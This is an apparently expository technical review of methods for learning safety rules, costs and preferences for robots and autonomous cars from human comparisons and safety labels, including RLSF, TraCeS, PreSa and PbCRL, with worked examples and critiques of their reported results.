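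They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both took as input a summary of each run's motion, along with the run's unweighted robustness.

| | Stop sign: answers predicted | Crossing: answers predicted | Safe run ranked above unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% |

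In the first two columns, the methods' accuracy differs by less than half a question out of 15, so building in the rules did not noticeably reduce it. Inconsistent answers were a bigger problem. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods predicted less accurately for those who contradicted themselves more often.

The last column comes from a separate test with one participant's answers and 100 pairs of a legal and an illegal run at the stop sign. The 100 per cent follows from algebra, and a Bradley–Terry model would achieve it too if a rule checker first removed the illegal runs. The 40 and 31 per cent are more informative, because they come from models that had learned only from legal driving and did worse than chance when a pair included an illegal run. After training on 50 of the pairs, the support vector machine got all of the remaining 50 right and the Bradley–Terry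 model got 87 per cent right. But this training requires someone to produce realistic violations.

Fifty comparisons were a lot to ask of one person. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024) asked each person for at most 12, choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. Eleven people in a driving simulator compared legal runs recorded by professional racing drivers. The program then predicted three more choices per person and scenario, and got about 50 of the 63 right (79 per cent). These choices were fairly easy to predict, because each was between the program's top-ranked run and a lower-ranked one, and one of every three used the lowest-ranked run.

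One run ranked fourth under one participant's learned weights. A copy with a little random noise added broke the rules and ranked last. Karagulle and colleagues count this drop as a strength, and it is one if the rule sets the boundary between safe and unsafe correctly. But measurement errors matter near that boundary, as they did for the four-legged robot, and the weights add no margin for them.

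More recent work on "preference-aligned" driving often keeps explicit safety rules but doesn't ask people for their preferences. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes one method that combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, and another in which a model that processes images and text generates the preferences. *STAGE* (2026) uses comparison rules as a cheap substitute for human raters when it learns how aggressive a driving style is. In *Drive My Way* (2026), people rated the resulting drives from 0 to 10, including for perceived safety. They noticed that an instruction to drive aggressively produced higher speeds and shorter following distances. Both are matters of style in the ordinary sense, but following more closely reduces the gap that a safety rule would protect.

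### Tastes that the weights cannot express

Two weights can't represent every preference, even among safe runs. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider four runs with margins of (8, ⅛), (2, ½), (½, 2) and (⅛, 8) on two rules. There are 24 ways to rank these runs, and the paper lists seven as possible with some choice of weights. The correct number seems to be six, because two of the seven would require the first weight to be both larger and smaller than the second, and the list omits one ranking that is possible. In all six, either (8, ⅛) or (⅛, 8) comes last, so the formula can't fit a passenger whose least favourite run is (2, ½) or (½, 2).

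The engineer can fix this by writing the same pair of rules twice, joined by "or", and giving each copy its own weights. All 24 rankings then become possible, and the definition of a violation stays the same. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help. Adding weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better fit, and the engineer has to think about the form of the rules as well as their content.

None of the participants in the two driving studies saw a car drive according to what they had taught it. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) did use learned weights to plan motion, but for a simulated robot and with preferences they made up. The robot had to visit one of two areas and then reach a third, while avoiding a forbidden square. Five comparisons determined the weights, and reversing one comparison produced a different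 path. They also replaced the random search with an exact one by taking logarithms, which turn the product of a weight and a margin into a sum. Standard optimisation software handles sums much more easily than products.

### When every option breaks a rule

The guarantee covers a choice between a safe run and an unsafe one. Sometimes every option is unsafe, and then the learned weights can cause harm.

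The passenger who preferred run A, which left the pedestrian more room, had learned weights of 0.5 for distance and 1 for speed. Suppose that in an emergency the car can either pass within 1 metre of the pedestrian, a margin of −1, or exceed the speed limit by 0.75 m/s, a margin of −0.75. With equal weights, the scores are −1 and −0.75, so a controller that maximises the score chooses to speed. With the passenger's weights, the scores are −0.5 and −0.75, so it passes within a metre of the pedestrian, even though the passenger preferred more distance. This happens because a low weight makes a rule count for more while its margin is positive but for less once the margin is negative.

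To avoid this, engineers can use the learned weights only to compare legal runs, and rank violations by a fixed order. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe such an order for 19 driving rules in *ScenicRules*. To show why one is needed, they cite a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Each broken rule adds 2^m to a run's error, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. In their four-rule example, a collision adds 8 and the other violations add 4, 1 and 1, so breaking all three of the other rules is still better than a collision. They compared the rules and their order with a public dataset of people's preferences between trajectories and report good agreement.

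### A learned objective inside fixed constraints

Model predictive control already separates rules from preferences. The constraints determine which plans are allowed, and an *objective*, a formula that scores plans, determines which allowed plan the controller carries out. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, learn the objective from comparisons and leave the constraints unchanged. They use the Bradley–Terry model with −σ as the utility, where σ is the objective and lower is better. In their tests, σ is a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the target and the squared control forces at each step, and they learn its 24 weights.

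The controller can't pick a plan that breaks a limit, whatever the learned σ is, as long as the model of the machine is accurate and at least one allowed plan exists. The limits alone don't make the machine settle at its target, and Krupa and colleagues say stability needs separate attention.

The test used a simulated system of three objects connected by springs, with forces of at most 1 acting on the outer two. The comparisons were between pairs drawn from 50 runs and came from a formula with its own hidden objective, not from people. After 20 comparisons, the learned controller's average score on the hidden objective, where lower is better, was 36 per cent higher than that of a controller that used this objective directly. After 1,000 comparisons, it was 1.3 per cent higher. Controllers using random objectives scored 83 per cent higher.

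The share of comparisons predicted correctly is a less useful measure here, because a random objective already got 82.6 per cent right. It probably scored so high because the runs in a pair began from different positions, and a run that starts far from the target looks worse by almost any standard. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on choosing better questions, pairs only runs that start from the same state.

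The second test shows, probably unintentionally, how much the constraints matter. This time the formula ranked the run that settled faster higher and used the lower peak force only to break ties. Krupa and colleagues removed the force limits to give the controller more freedom. After 1,000 comparisons, the typical run settled in 8 steps, compared with 10 for random objectives, and the peak force averaged 2.38, more than twice the old limit. Without the tie-break, the typical run settled in 5 steps and the peak force averaged 6.38.

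A limit on force is easy to keep, however, because the controller can always push less. A limit on the gap to the car in front is harder. If the controlled car approaches too fast, no plan can keep the limit, so the engineer has to choose constraints that prevent this, which again means finding a safe set. Krupa and colleagues' tests included no constraint of this kind.

### A danger that nobody wrote down

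Fixed rules protect only against dangers that someone thought of. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars at a legal speed, and the passenger calls this unsafe because a door might open. If the rules cover only pedestrians and speed, a run close to the parked cars and a run further out can have identical margins. The two runs then have the same score under any weights, so the controller cannot learn to prefer the run further out, however many comparisons it is given.

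The engineer could add the distance to parked cars to the formula with a threshold so low that every reasonable run meets it. Karagulle and colleagues did something similar in the simulator study, where they included generous limits on acceleration and jerk just to have more terms to weight. The passenger's answers could then teach the car to prefer more room but not to require it, because the threshold stays where the engineer put it. For the same reason, the answers could not correct a wrong threshold, such as a 2-metre rule that is too lax on an icy road.

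Comparisons may even hide the fact that a rule is missing. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay also used their method to predict the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza from rules about factors such as grid position, pit stops and lap times. When they left out the lap-time rule and counted cars that dropped out, the share of pairs from past races that the formula put in the right order rose from 85 to 90 per cent, but its accuracy on the 2025 race fell from 85 to 65 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the fit to past races would have concluded that the formula was better without the lap-time rule.

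They say the main limitation of their method is that it relies on experts who can write such formulas, and suggest that language models might one day translate plain descriptions into rules. But someone would still have to describe the danger. If a person says "that was unsafe" about a run that broke no rule, neither the weighted rules nor the learned objective can use that statement. An engineer has to work out what caused the complaint and write the new rule by hand.

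## How can a single "unsafe" label on a long run show which moments were dangerous?

Given enough labelled runs, a program can search for the dangerous moments by looking for states that appear in unsafe runs and never in safe ones. A single "unsafe" label does not identify these moments, but comparing runs can spare an engineer from always having to find the cause by hand. Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for dividing the blame for an outcome among the steps that led to it.

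*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method for inferring which moments were unsafe from labels on longer stretches of a run. The engineer supplies the reward and the cost threshold, and the program learns the cost. Each state-action pair has a cost of either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The evaluator watches a whole run and then labels it in segments of equal length, marking a segment unsafe if even one step in it was unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expected people to apply this rule more consistently than a count of unsafe moments or a general impression. The program then fits the cost to the labels, improves the controller by constrained reinforcement learning, collects new runs and repeats the process.

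### From one label to a cost for every step

Let p₁ be the program's estimate of the probability that the first step of a segment was safe, p₂ the same for the second step, and so on. A segment is safe only if all its k steps are, so

P(segment labelled safe) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

As with comparisons, the program could look for the estimates that make the labels most probable. A "safe" label pushes up all the estimates in the segment. An "unsafe" label requires only a small product, which a single estimate near zero can produce. In principle, this lets the program single out one dangerous step in an unsafe run, because safe runs push up the estimates for the other steps.

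Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities causes numerical problems on long segments. If an untrained network gives every step a probability of 0.5, the product over 500 steps is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which rounds to zero in single precision. Even at 0.99 per step, the product is only 0.007. In both cases, the predicted probability that the segment is unsafe is already above 0.99, so an "unsafe" label corrects almost nothing and doesn't help identify which step was unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train a network this way, the corrections either vanished or exploded.

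They therefore changed the formula for unsafe segments. In place of 1 − p₁p₂…p_k, the probability that at least one step was unsafe, they used

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

which is the probability that every step was unsafe. The logarithm of this is a sum with one term per step, so nothing collapses. The resulting *surrogate loss* is never lower than the original one, so making it small makes the original small too. In practice, the program cuts each segment into steps, gives every step its segment's label, and trains an ordinary classifier. If a robot leaves its permitted area for three steps of a 500-step run, the 497 harmless steps get the label "unsafe" as well. The hope is that these steps also occur in plenty of safe segments.

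If a state occurs d_g times in safe segments and d_b times in unsafe ones, the surrogate loss is lowest at

p_safe = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

and the program gives the state a cost of 1 if p_safe is below one half. Suppose the robot crosses a harmless patch of floor once in each of ten segments. Four of them are safe, and six are unsafe because of something that happened elsewhere. The patch contributes −4 ln p − 6 ln(1 − p) to the loss, which is lowest where 4/p = 6/(1 − p), at p = 0.4. The program therefore treats a harmless patch of floor as dangerous.

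Under the labelling rule, a safe label on a segment means that every state in it is safe, so any one of the four safe segments was enough to show that the patch was safe. The original formula could have used this information, but the surrogate takes a majority vote. The problem is worst for states that every run passes through. For example, if the evaluator labels whole runs and more than half of them are unsafe, even the starting position counts as unsafe.

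### Errors on the side of caution

A state that really is unsafe never occurs in a safe segment. Its d_g is zero, so p_safe is zero and the program always gives it a cost of 1. Only harmless states can end up with the wrong cost. Leaving aside the discount on later steps, this means that for any controller

learned cost − true cost = expected visits to harmless states with d_b > d_g

The right-hand side cannot be negative. Suppose a controller spends 5 steps of an average run in unsafe states and 20 on floor wrongly judged unsafe. Its true cost is 5 and its learned cost is 25, so with a threshold of 10 the program rejects an acceptable controller. It can't accept a controller whose true cost exceeds 10, because the true cost is never higher than the learned cost. Chirra and colleagues state as a corollary that any controller that is safe under the learned cost is safe under the true one.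 The bias is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

The corollary needs three conditions that real systems will not meet exactly. One is that every state has appeared in the labelled runs, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite set of runs covers them all. RLSF shows the evaluator runs that contain enough new states, but the network still has to estimate safety for the states in between, and it may classify an unlabelled danger as safe.

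The labels also have to be free of errors. Suppose the robot clips a box in ten segments, and the evaluator misses it in six that contain no other danger. Then p_safe is 0.6, the program classifies clipping the box as safe, and the learned cost can fall below the true one. The majority vote gives some protection, since with four misses out of ten the program would still have classified the contact as unsafe. If one "safe" label were enough to classify a state as safe, a single miss would have caused the error. But a viewer can repeatedly miss a brief contact in a long run.

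Finally, the program has to find the best-fitting costs and then a controller that stays under the threshold. In one task below, a small car drives to a goal among obstacles. The program had a label for every step, so the bias should have been zero, but the average cost was still 41.25, above the threshold of 40. A controller trained on the true cost averaged 41.67, so the learned cost probably didn't cause the excess.

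Excessive caution can also sustain itself. If the program overestimates the cost of a region, the controller avoids it and never collects the "safe" labels that would correct the mistake. Underestimates get corrected because the controller goes to those regions. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason their controllers became too cautious when the program kept only about the last two rounds of labels. Raising the threshold by a constant to offset the bias improved results in the one task where they tested it, but the guarantee still holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance. When Li and colleagues retested RLSF in 2026, it had the lowest return and the lowest cost of the methods they compared, which they attributed to overestimated costs.

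### Eleven tasks and no human evaluator

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks, with six training runs each. In seven of them, it earned roughly 80 per cent or more of the return of a standard method that knew the true cost. The comparison is a strict one, because it sets RLSF's average against the best single run of the other method. Here are six of the tasks:

| Task | What counts as unsafe | Runs shown | Labels needed | Return, compared with known cost |
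|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Leaving a strip | 890 | 890 | 80% |
| Car Circle | Leaving a strip | 1,063 | 1,063 | 65% |
| Walker2d | Moving too fast | 4,170 | 4,170 | 94% |
| Point Goal | Hitting obstacles | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 94% |
| Car Goal | Hitting obstacles | 3,867 | 3.9 million | 89% |
| Point Push | Hitting obstacles | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 45% |

The jump in the fourth column reflects differences in segment length. In seven of the 11 tasks, one label covered a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the four Goal and Push tasks, every step needed its own label, because the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label on a long segment hardly helps identify the contact. Using longer segments in Point Goal increased the bias and reduced performance considerably.

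At one label per second, labeling Point Goal would take a person three months of nonstop work. A sensible interface would let the person mark stretches of video instead, but that would still take far more work than giving one label per run. Whole-run labels worked only on tasks where the danger was simply a position or speed beyond a fixed limit. An engineer could have written those cost functions in one line, so these tasks had the least need for labels.

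A script that knew the true cost produced all of these labels, so the condition that labels be error-free held by design. Chirra and colleagues list the scripted labeling as a limitation, along with the need for step-by-step labels, and recommend experiments with people.

The RLSF experiments also included three highway scenarios in a simple driving simulator: a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking in the oncoming lane. RLSF's violation rate was comparable to that of the method that was given the cost, and far below that of a controller that only maximised reward. These scenarios also needed a label for every step, this time because the untrained controller drove so badly that almost all long segments contained a violation, and the evaluator would have had to label nearly all of them unsafe.

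A learned cost can be reused on a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs with a simple robot called Point, then used them to train Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, without any new labels. They had left Point's own motion sensors out of the cost so that it depended only on the surroundings. Doggo earned a return of 2.00 on the Circle task, compared with 2.69 under the true cost, and 1.20 on the Goal task, compared with 1.45. Violations were no more frequent than under the true cost on either task. Each setting had only three training runs, but a cost that describes the surroundings instead of the robot ought to transfer.

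### How finely to cut a run

Two theoretical papers examine labeling schemes between one label per run and one per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide a run of H steps into m equal segments and assume each segment gets a thumbs up or down. The chance of a thumbs up is a sigmoid function of the segment's total reward. Over a long segment, this total can be so high or so low that the label is nearly always the same, whether or not any particular action was good.

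Their bound on the reward lost while the program is learning contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward possible in one step and m is the number of segments. If H·r_max is 10, the factor is 148 for one segment, 2.7 for five and 1.6 for ten, so most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of this kind. If people could report the total reward as a number, cutting the run more finely would make little difference.

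*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to very large sets of states. The program can also choose where to cut each run, and equal segments still give the best bound. Both papers are about rewards, and a thumbs-down in them does not mean "something in here was unsafe". But the highway scenarios had much the same problem, since a label that hardly ever changes carries hardly any information.

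### Finding the moment a run went wrong

RLSF assumes that danger belongs to single states, but sometimes it builds up over time. A passenger may accept a car briefly leaving its lane to avoid a pothole, but object if it stays out too long. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) handles this by labelling the run up to a given point as safe or unsafe. It assumes that once a run becomes unsafe, it stays unsafe.

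Their program estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable after each step. Suppose this is 0.96 after step 40, 0.95 after step 41 and 0.19 after step 42. Step 41 multiplied it by 0.99 and step 42 by 0.2. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so step 41 costs 0.01 and step 42 costs 1.6. The network keeps a summary of the run so far, so the same manoeuvre can have a low cost early on and a high cost later. Low and colleagues kept the original product formula that Chirra and colleagues had abandoned. They add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and limit how negative each logarithm can be.

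The engineer specifies the share of runs that should be acceptable, usually 90 per cent, rather than a cost threshold. The program then keeps the average total cost below −ln 0.9, or 0.105. This limit is also stricter than necessary. If nine runs out of ten are certainly acceptable and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance of being so, the average probability is 0.901, which meets the target. But the average cost is 0.46, so the program rejects the controller.

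In tests on 12 simulated tasks with a true cost limit of 25, TraCeS kept the average cost under the limit in every task. Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on eight of the tasks and gave it the limit. RLSF stayed under 25 in seven, but in five of those its cost was below 6, leaving most of the allowance unused. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight. Low and colleagues report using the same labelling strategy for both methods, which may have put RLSF at a disadvantage because it is designed for labels where "unsafe" means that something in the segment was unsafe, not that a running total had passed a limit.

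The number of labelled runs understates the labelling work here as well. In most tasks the program received a label every 20 steps, or 50 labels for a run of 1,000 steps. However, a run that becomes unsafe cannot recover, so a viewer can supply all 50 labels by marking the moment it went wrong, much as Feldman and colleagues' viewers did by stopping the video. For the simulated runner HalfCheetah, knowing that moment helped more than having extra runs. Its average cost was 21 with 1,000 runs labelled at intervals, but 51, twice the limit, with 5,000 runs labelled only at the end.

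Low and colleagues describe their method as robust to moderate label noise. This held for three of the four tasks they tested with up to 10 per cent of labels flipped. In the fourth, a hopping robot, flipping 5 per cent raised the average cost from 18 to 34.

In another small test, a person labelled 100 runs for each of three training runs according to whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. Afterwards, the robot stayed up in 20 of 30 trials with TraCeS and 15 of 30 with RLSF. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance, and even with TraCeS the robot fell a third of the time, which is not a good result.

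### Skipping the cost altogether

Errors in a learned cost can grow when a program optimises a controller against it. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) instead train the controller directly from people's judgements of recorded runs. For each pair of segments, a person says which one did the task better and whether each was safe. Their method, PreSa, uses a fixed collection of runs, so the controlled system doesn't have to operate during training.

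The program first trains a reference controller to imitate all the recordings. It then gives each segment a score:

score = β × sum over all steps of ln(π_new / π_ref)

Here π_new and π_ref are the probabilities with which the new controller and the reference would take the recorded action, and β is a constant. The score is high if the new controller is more likely than the reference to behave as in the segment. Subtracting the average score and applying a sigmoid function gives the probability that the segment is safe. If β is 1, the average is zero and the new controller is 5 per cent more likely than the reference to take each of 64 recorded actions, the score is 3.1 and the probability is 0.96. The program requires the correct label to have an average probability of at least, say, 0.95. Among the controllers that meet this condition, it looks for the one that best fits the comparisons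 according to a Bradley–Terry model.

This does not solve the credit-assignment problem. An "unsafe" label makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones, just as RLSF's surrogate loss treats every state in the segment as unsafe. There is also no cost function for an engineer to inspect or use on another robot. Still, longer segments did no obvious harm in the tests. On one set of tasks, where the cost limit was 1, the average cost was 1.06 for segments of 32 steps, 0.81 for 64 and 0.90 for 128.

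In the main tests, a program generated comparisons and labels for 10,000 pairs of segments per task. PreSa's average cost was below the limit in 31 of 38 tasks, compared with 11 for a method that first learns a reward and a cost. On one set of eight tasks, 2,000 pairs worked nearly as well as 10,000, but 100 were too few. Removing the comparisons in which the preferred segment was unsafe made the controllers less safe and much worse at their tasks, presumably because an unsafe segment can still show how to do the task.

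Gong and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, training controllers only to imitate the recorded runs that were safe overall. Like PreSa's, these controllers stayed below the limit in 31 of 38 tasks. They earned more reward than PreSa's in two of the three sets of tasks and less in the third, the driving tasks. Gong and colleagues class this method among those with access to the true costs, but it needs only one correct safety label for every run in the collection. Where people can provide those labels, this is the first method to try.

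Gong and colleagues then collected answers from people for two tasks in a driving simulator, an intersection and a U-turn. Without knowing which method had produced each drive, people judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63 per cent for the method that learns a reward and a cost first. A third controller, trained only on comparisons of overall quality, reached 77 per cent. Asking about safety separately seems to have helped, although there were only 30 drives per method and task.

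## Why can comparisons make a dangerous controller look acceptable?

Constrained reinforcement learning limits a controller's average cost, but a program can rank every run correctly and still get that average wrong. Suppose a robot makes ten runs among obstacles. Nine cost 5 points each, and the tenth costs 200 because the robot gets stuck. The limit on the average is 20.

| | Nine ordinary runs | Tenth run | Average |
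|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 each | 200 | 24.5 |
| Learned cost | 5 each | 60 | 10.5 |

The learned costs agree with every comparison, because the tenth run still comes last. They also agree with every safety label, because 60 is above the limit and 5 is below it. But their average is well under 20, so the program accepts a controller that is actually over the limit. It would make the same mistake with any learned cost between 20 and 155 for the tenth run.

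Safety labels settle the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave open by showing where the limit lies, but they don't show how far beyond it a bad run went. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the scores, while comparisons with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes also reveal the size of the differences. If a person prefers A to B 73 times in 100 and A to C 88 times in 100, then C is further below A than B is.

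For very bad runs, error rates stop showing how much worse one run is than another, because people hardly ever get such comparisons wrong. The Bradley–Terry model predicts one mistake in about 22,000 answers when two runs differ by 10 units of noise, and one in about 485 million when they differ by 20. Telling these two cases apart would take tens of thousands of answers about the same pair. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for language models: two people can agree on the better answer to every prompt and still prefer different models, because they give the prompts different weight.

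### A few very expensive runs

Li and colleagues argue that safety costs often have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few runs have far higher costs than the rest, because one minor collision can set off a chain of further failures. They looked at 5,000 runs of Goal, a simulated task in which a robot drives to one target after another among obstacles. The true costs had a long tail and averaged above the limit. A plain Bradley–Terry model, trained on comparisons and safety labels, estimated a roughly symmetric spread of costs for the same runs, with an average below the limit.

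The label formula helps explain the symmetry. Write Ĉ for the learned cost of a run, on a scale where the limit is zero. Then

P(run labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ĉ))

Training raises the learned costs of unsafe runs and lowers those of safe runs, but by less and less as the predicted label becomes more certain. In the example above, suppose the nine ordinary runs have learned costs of −2. The tenth would need a learned cost above 18 to bring the average over the limit. But at 5, the formula already gives a 99.3 per cent probability of an "unsafe" label, so training on the labels barely raises the cost further.

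A run's learned cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, so a program that learned the right cost for each collision would also assign the right cost to the high-cost run. The formulas allow this solution, but they don't favour it over others that fit the answers equally well.

### How PbCRL pushes the costs apart

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), makes two changes to the plain Bradley–Terry model, in which a safety label is a comparison between a run and an imaginary run exactly on the limit.

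The main one is the *dead zone*. For runs labelled unsafe, PbCRL replaces the formula above with

P(run labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Ĉ − δ)))

where δ is a positive number, 1 to begin with. An unsafe run now has to reach δ, not just zero, before the formula gives its label a probability of one half. Take an unsafe run with a learned cost of 2. Under the plain formula its label has a probability of 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the strength of the push upwards. With the dead zone, the probability is 0.73 and the push is 0.27. Safe runs keep the old formula.

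The other change is a *signal-to-noise* term, which rewards the program for spreading out the learned costs:

−ζ × variance of learned costs / entropy of the comparison answers

The entropy measures how evenly the answers split between the first and second run of each pair, and ζ is a small weight. Li and colleagues added this term because a nearly flat cost gives the controller little guidance on what to change. They support it with an upper bound on the size of corrections to the controller. The bound rises with variance, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee larger corrections.

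In the tests on Goal, the term improved the return but made little difference to the final cost. With ζ at 0.001, the controller finished with a return of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5. Without the term, it finished with a return of 20.7 and a cost of 18.4, though its cost was still 24.8 halfway through training. Increasing ζ to 0.01 reduced the final return to 6.5.

### Training first on old runs, then on new ones

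PbCRL first trains the cost on recorded runs, using 18,000 queries. It then starts training the controller and uses another 2,000 queries on the runs this produces. The second stage matters because the new controller reaches situations that are rare in the recordings. When the cost was trained only on recordings, the controller exceeded the limit on two tasks. Its cost was 22.70 on Goal, where the limit was 20, and 37.48 on Push, where the robot has to move a box and the limit was 35. The full method reduced these costs to 18.50 and 34.86.

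The recordings came from a controller that Li and colleagues trained with the true cost. This is convenient in a simulator, but an engineer who needs people to define the cost wouldn't have such a controller.

During the second stage, PbCRL also adjusts δ by comparing the share of new runs whose learned cost is above zero with the share that the evaluator labelled unsafe. This is meant to correct underestimated risk when too few runs are above zero and overestimated risk when too many are. But the check can't detect the mistake in the opening example, where the shares match because one run in ten is unsafe under both the true and the learned costs. The check would be enough if the requirement were a maximum share of unsafe runs, as in TraCeS, but PbCRL is supposed to limit the average cost.

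The controller itself learns by a standard method that puts a price λ on each unit of learned cost. It maximises

expected reward − λ × expected learned cost

and after each round the program changes λ in proportion to the average learned cost. If the average is above zero, the price goes up and the controller becomes more careful. If it is below zero, the price comes down, though never below zero, and the controller takes more risks for the sake of reward. An underestimated cost therefore has consequences, because the controller will use up whatever allowance it appears to have.

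Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process converges to a locally optimal controller for the learned cost. The proof doesn't address whether the learned cost is correct.

### Results in simulation

Each method could make up to 20,000 queries, which a simulated evaluator answered using the true cost. The table gives averages over five training runs for Goal and for Button, a harder task in which the robot must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles and the other buttons.

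| Training method | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

On Button, the plain model's controller had an average learned cost of −0.51, within the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 27 per cent over the real limit. The plain model also predicted slightly more answers correctly than PbCRL, 82 per cent compared with 80, so anyone choosing between the two cost models by accuracy would have picked the one that led to the unsafe controller.

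PbCRL lost almost no return on these two tasks, but on Push its return was 3.20, compared with 4.77 for the controller trained on the true cost.

The plain model doesn't fail everywhere. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit, its cost was 4.91 against a limit of 5, and it got more reward than PbCRL. With the limit raised to 20, its cost was 20.43, about 2 per cent over. On the other two running tasks it exceeded the limit of 5 by 12 and 18 per cent, compared with 20 to 35 per cent on the three navigation tasks. Lighter tails in the running tasks' cost distributions could explain this pattern, since going slightly too fast need not lead to a string of further violations. But Li and colleagues compared the learned and true distributions only for the navigation tasks and one driving task.

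In two driving scenarios, a blocked road and a lane change, PbCRL's costs were 0.07 and 0.08, below the limit of 0.1. Li and colleagues report that the plain model exceeded the limit in both and that RLSF was too cautious. On the blocked road, however, the plain model's learned costs were about as close to the true distribution as PbCRL's, so a missing tail doesn't easily explain why the plain model did worse there. Another possible reason is compounding errors, which led Gong, Varakantham and Kumar to do without a learned cost.

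The only human judgements came from an existing dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, used in a test on a small language model. Another language model rated PbCRL's responses more harmless than the original model's in 82.1 per cent of cases, compared with 76.5 per cent for the plain method's responses.

### Why RLSF looks so cautious here

RLSF earned a much higher return in its own paper than in tests by Li and colleagues. Chirra and colleagues report a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08 on Point Goal, with a cost limit of 40. In the tests by Li and colleagues, RLSF's return on Goal was 5.78, and its cost was less than half the limit.

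The stricter limit accounts for little of this. A controller given the true cost earned 26.16 in the first paper (in its best run) and 23.50 in the second (on average), a drop of about a tenth. The labels explain it much better. Chirra and colleagues used millions of labels in this task, one for every step, whereas Li and colleagues had a budget of 20,000 queries. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results to labels on whole runs. On Goal, RLSF's average learned cost was 89.52 when the true cost was 8.20, so training kept pushing the controller to avoid safe places.

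Results on Walker2d fit this explanation. RLSF had only whole-run labels there even in its own paper, and its return fell from 94 per cent of the known-cost controller's to 79 per cent, a much smaller drop than on Goal.

The comparison is therefore fair as a test of what each method can do with a limited number of judgements about whole runs. It doesn't show how RLSF performs with the detailed labels it needs for small obstacles. RLSF did have one advantage, because it was given the true limit, while PbCRL had to infer it.

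### Does the dead zone restore the tail?

Li and colleagues measured how close the learned costs were to the true ones with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far one would have to move the costs in one distribution to turn it into the other. PbCRL had the smallest distance on all three navigation tasks. But it differs from the plain baseline in several ways, so the clearest evidence about the dead zone comes from tests that varied only δ:

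| δ | Goal: distance | Goal: answers predicted | Goal: return | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Push: distance | Push: cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 84% | 24.55 | 28.05 | 36.1 | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 85% | 24.79 | 27.46 | 35.8 | 40.26 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 87% | 23.41 | 18.50 | 20.3 | 34.86 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 88% | 22.51 | 16.49 | 23.6 | 30.91 |

The dead zone clearly makes the controller safer, but it is less clear whether it does so by recovering the true distribution. As δ rose from 1 to 2, the fit got worse on both tasks while the cost kept falling. On Goal, the model predicted the most answers correctly at δ = 2, despite the worse fit. A safety margin would produce the same steady fall in cost, whether or not the learned tail had the right shape.

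Li and colleagues prove that if training starts from the same point, an unsafe run always ends up with a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. They say this guarantees that the method recovers the heavy-tailed distribution, but the proof doesn't establish that either. It considers each unsafe run separately and doesn't use the run's true cost, so it treats a run that is one point over the limit exactly the same as one that is 180 points over.

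In the setting of the proof, the dead zone also can't raise the final cost of an unsafe run by more than δ. Subtracting δ from the run's learned cost turns the dead-zone formula back into the plain one, so training with the dead zone is the same as plain training from a starting point δ lower, with δ added back at the end. In the opening example, a δ of 1 could raise the learned cost of the tenth run from 5 to at most 6, but the program would reject the controller only if that cost were above 18. Real training is more complicated, because one network assigns costs to all runs and also has to fit the comparisons, but the dead zone itself does nothing to separate the worst runs from the merely bad ones.

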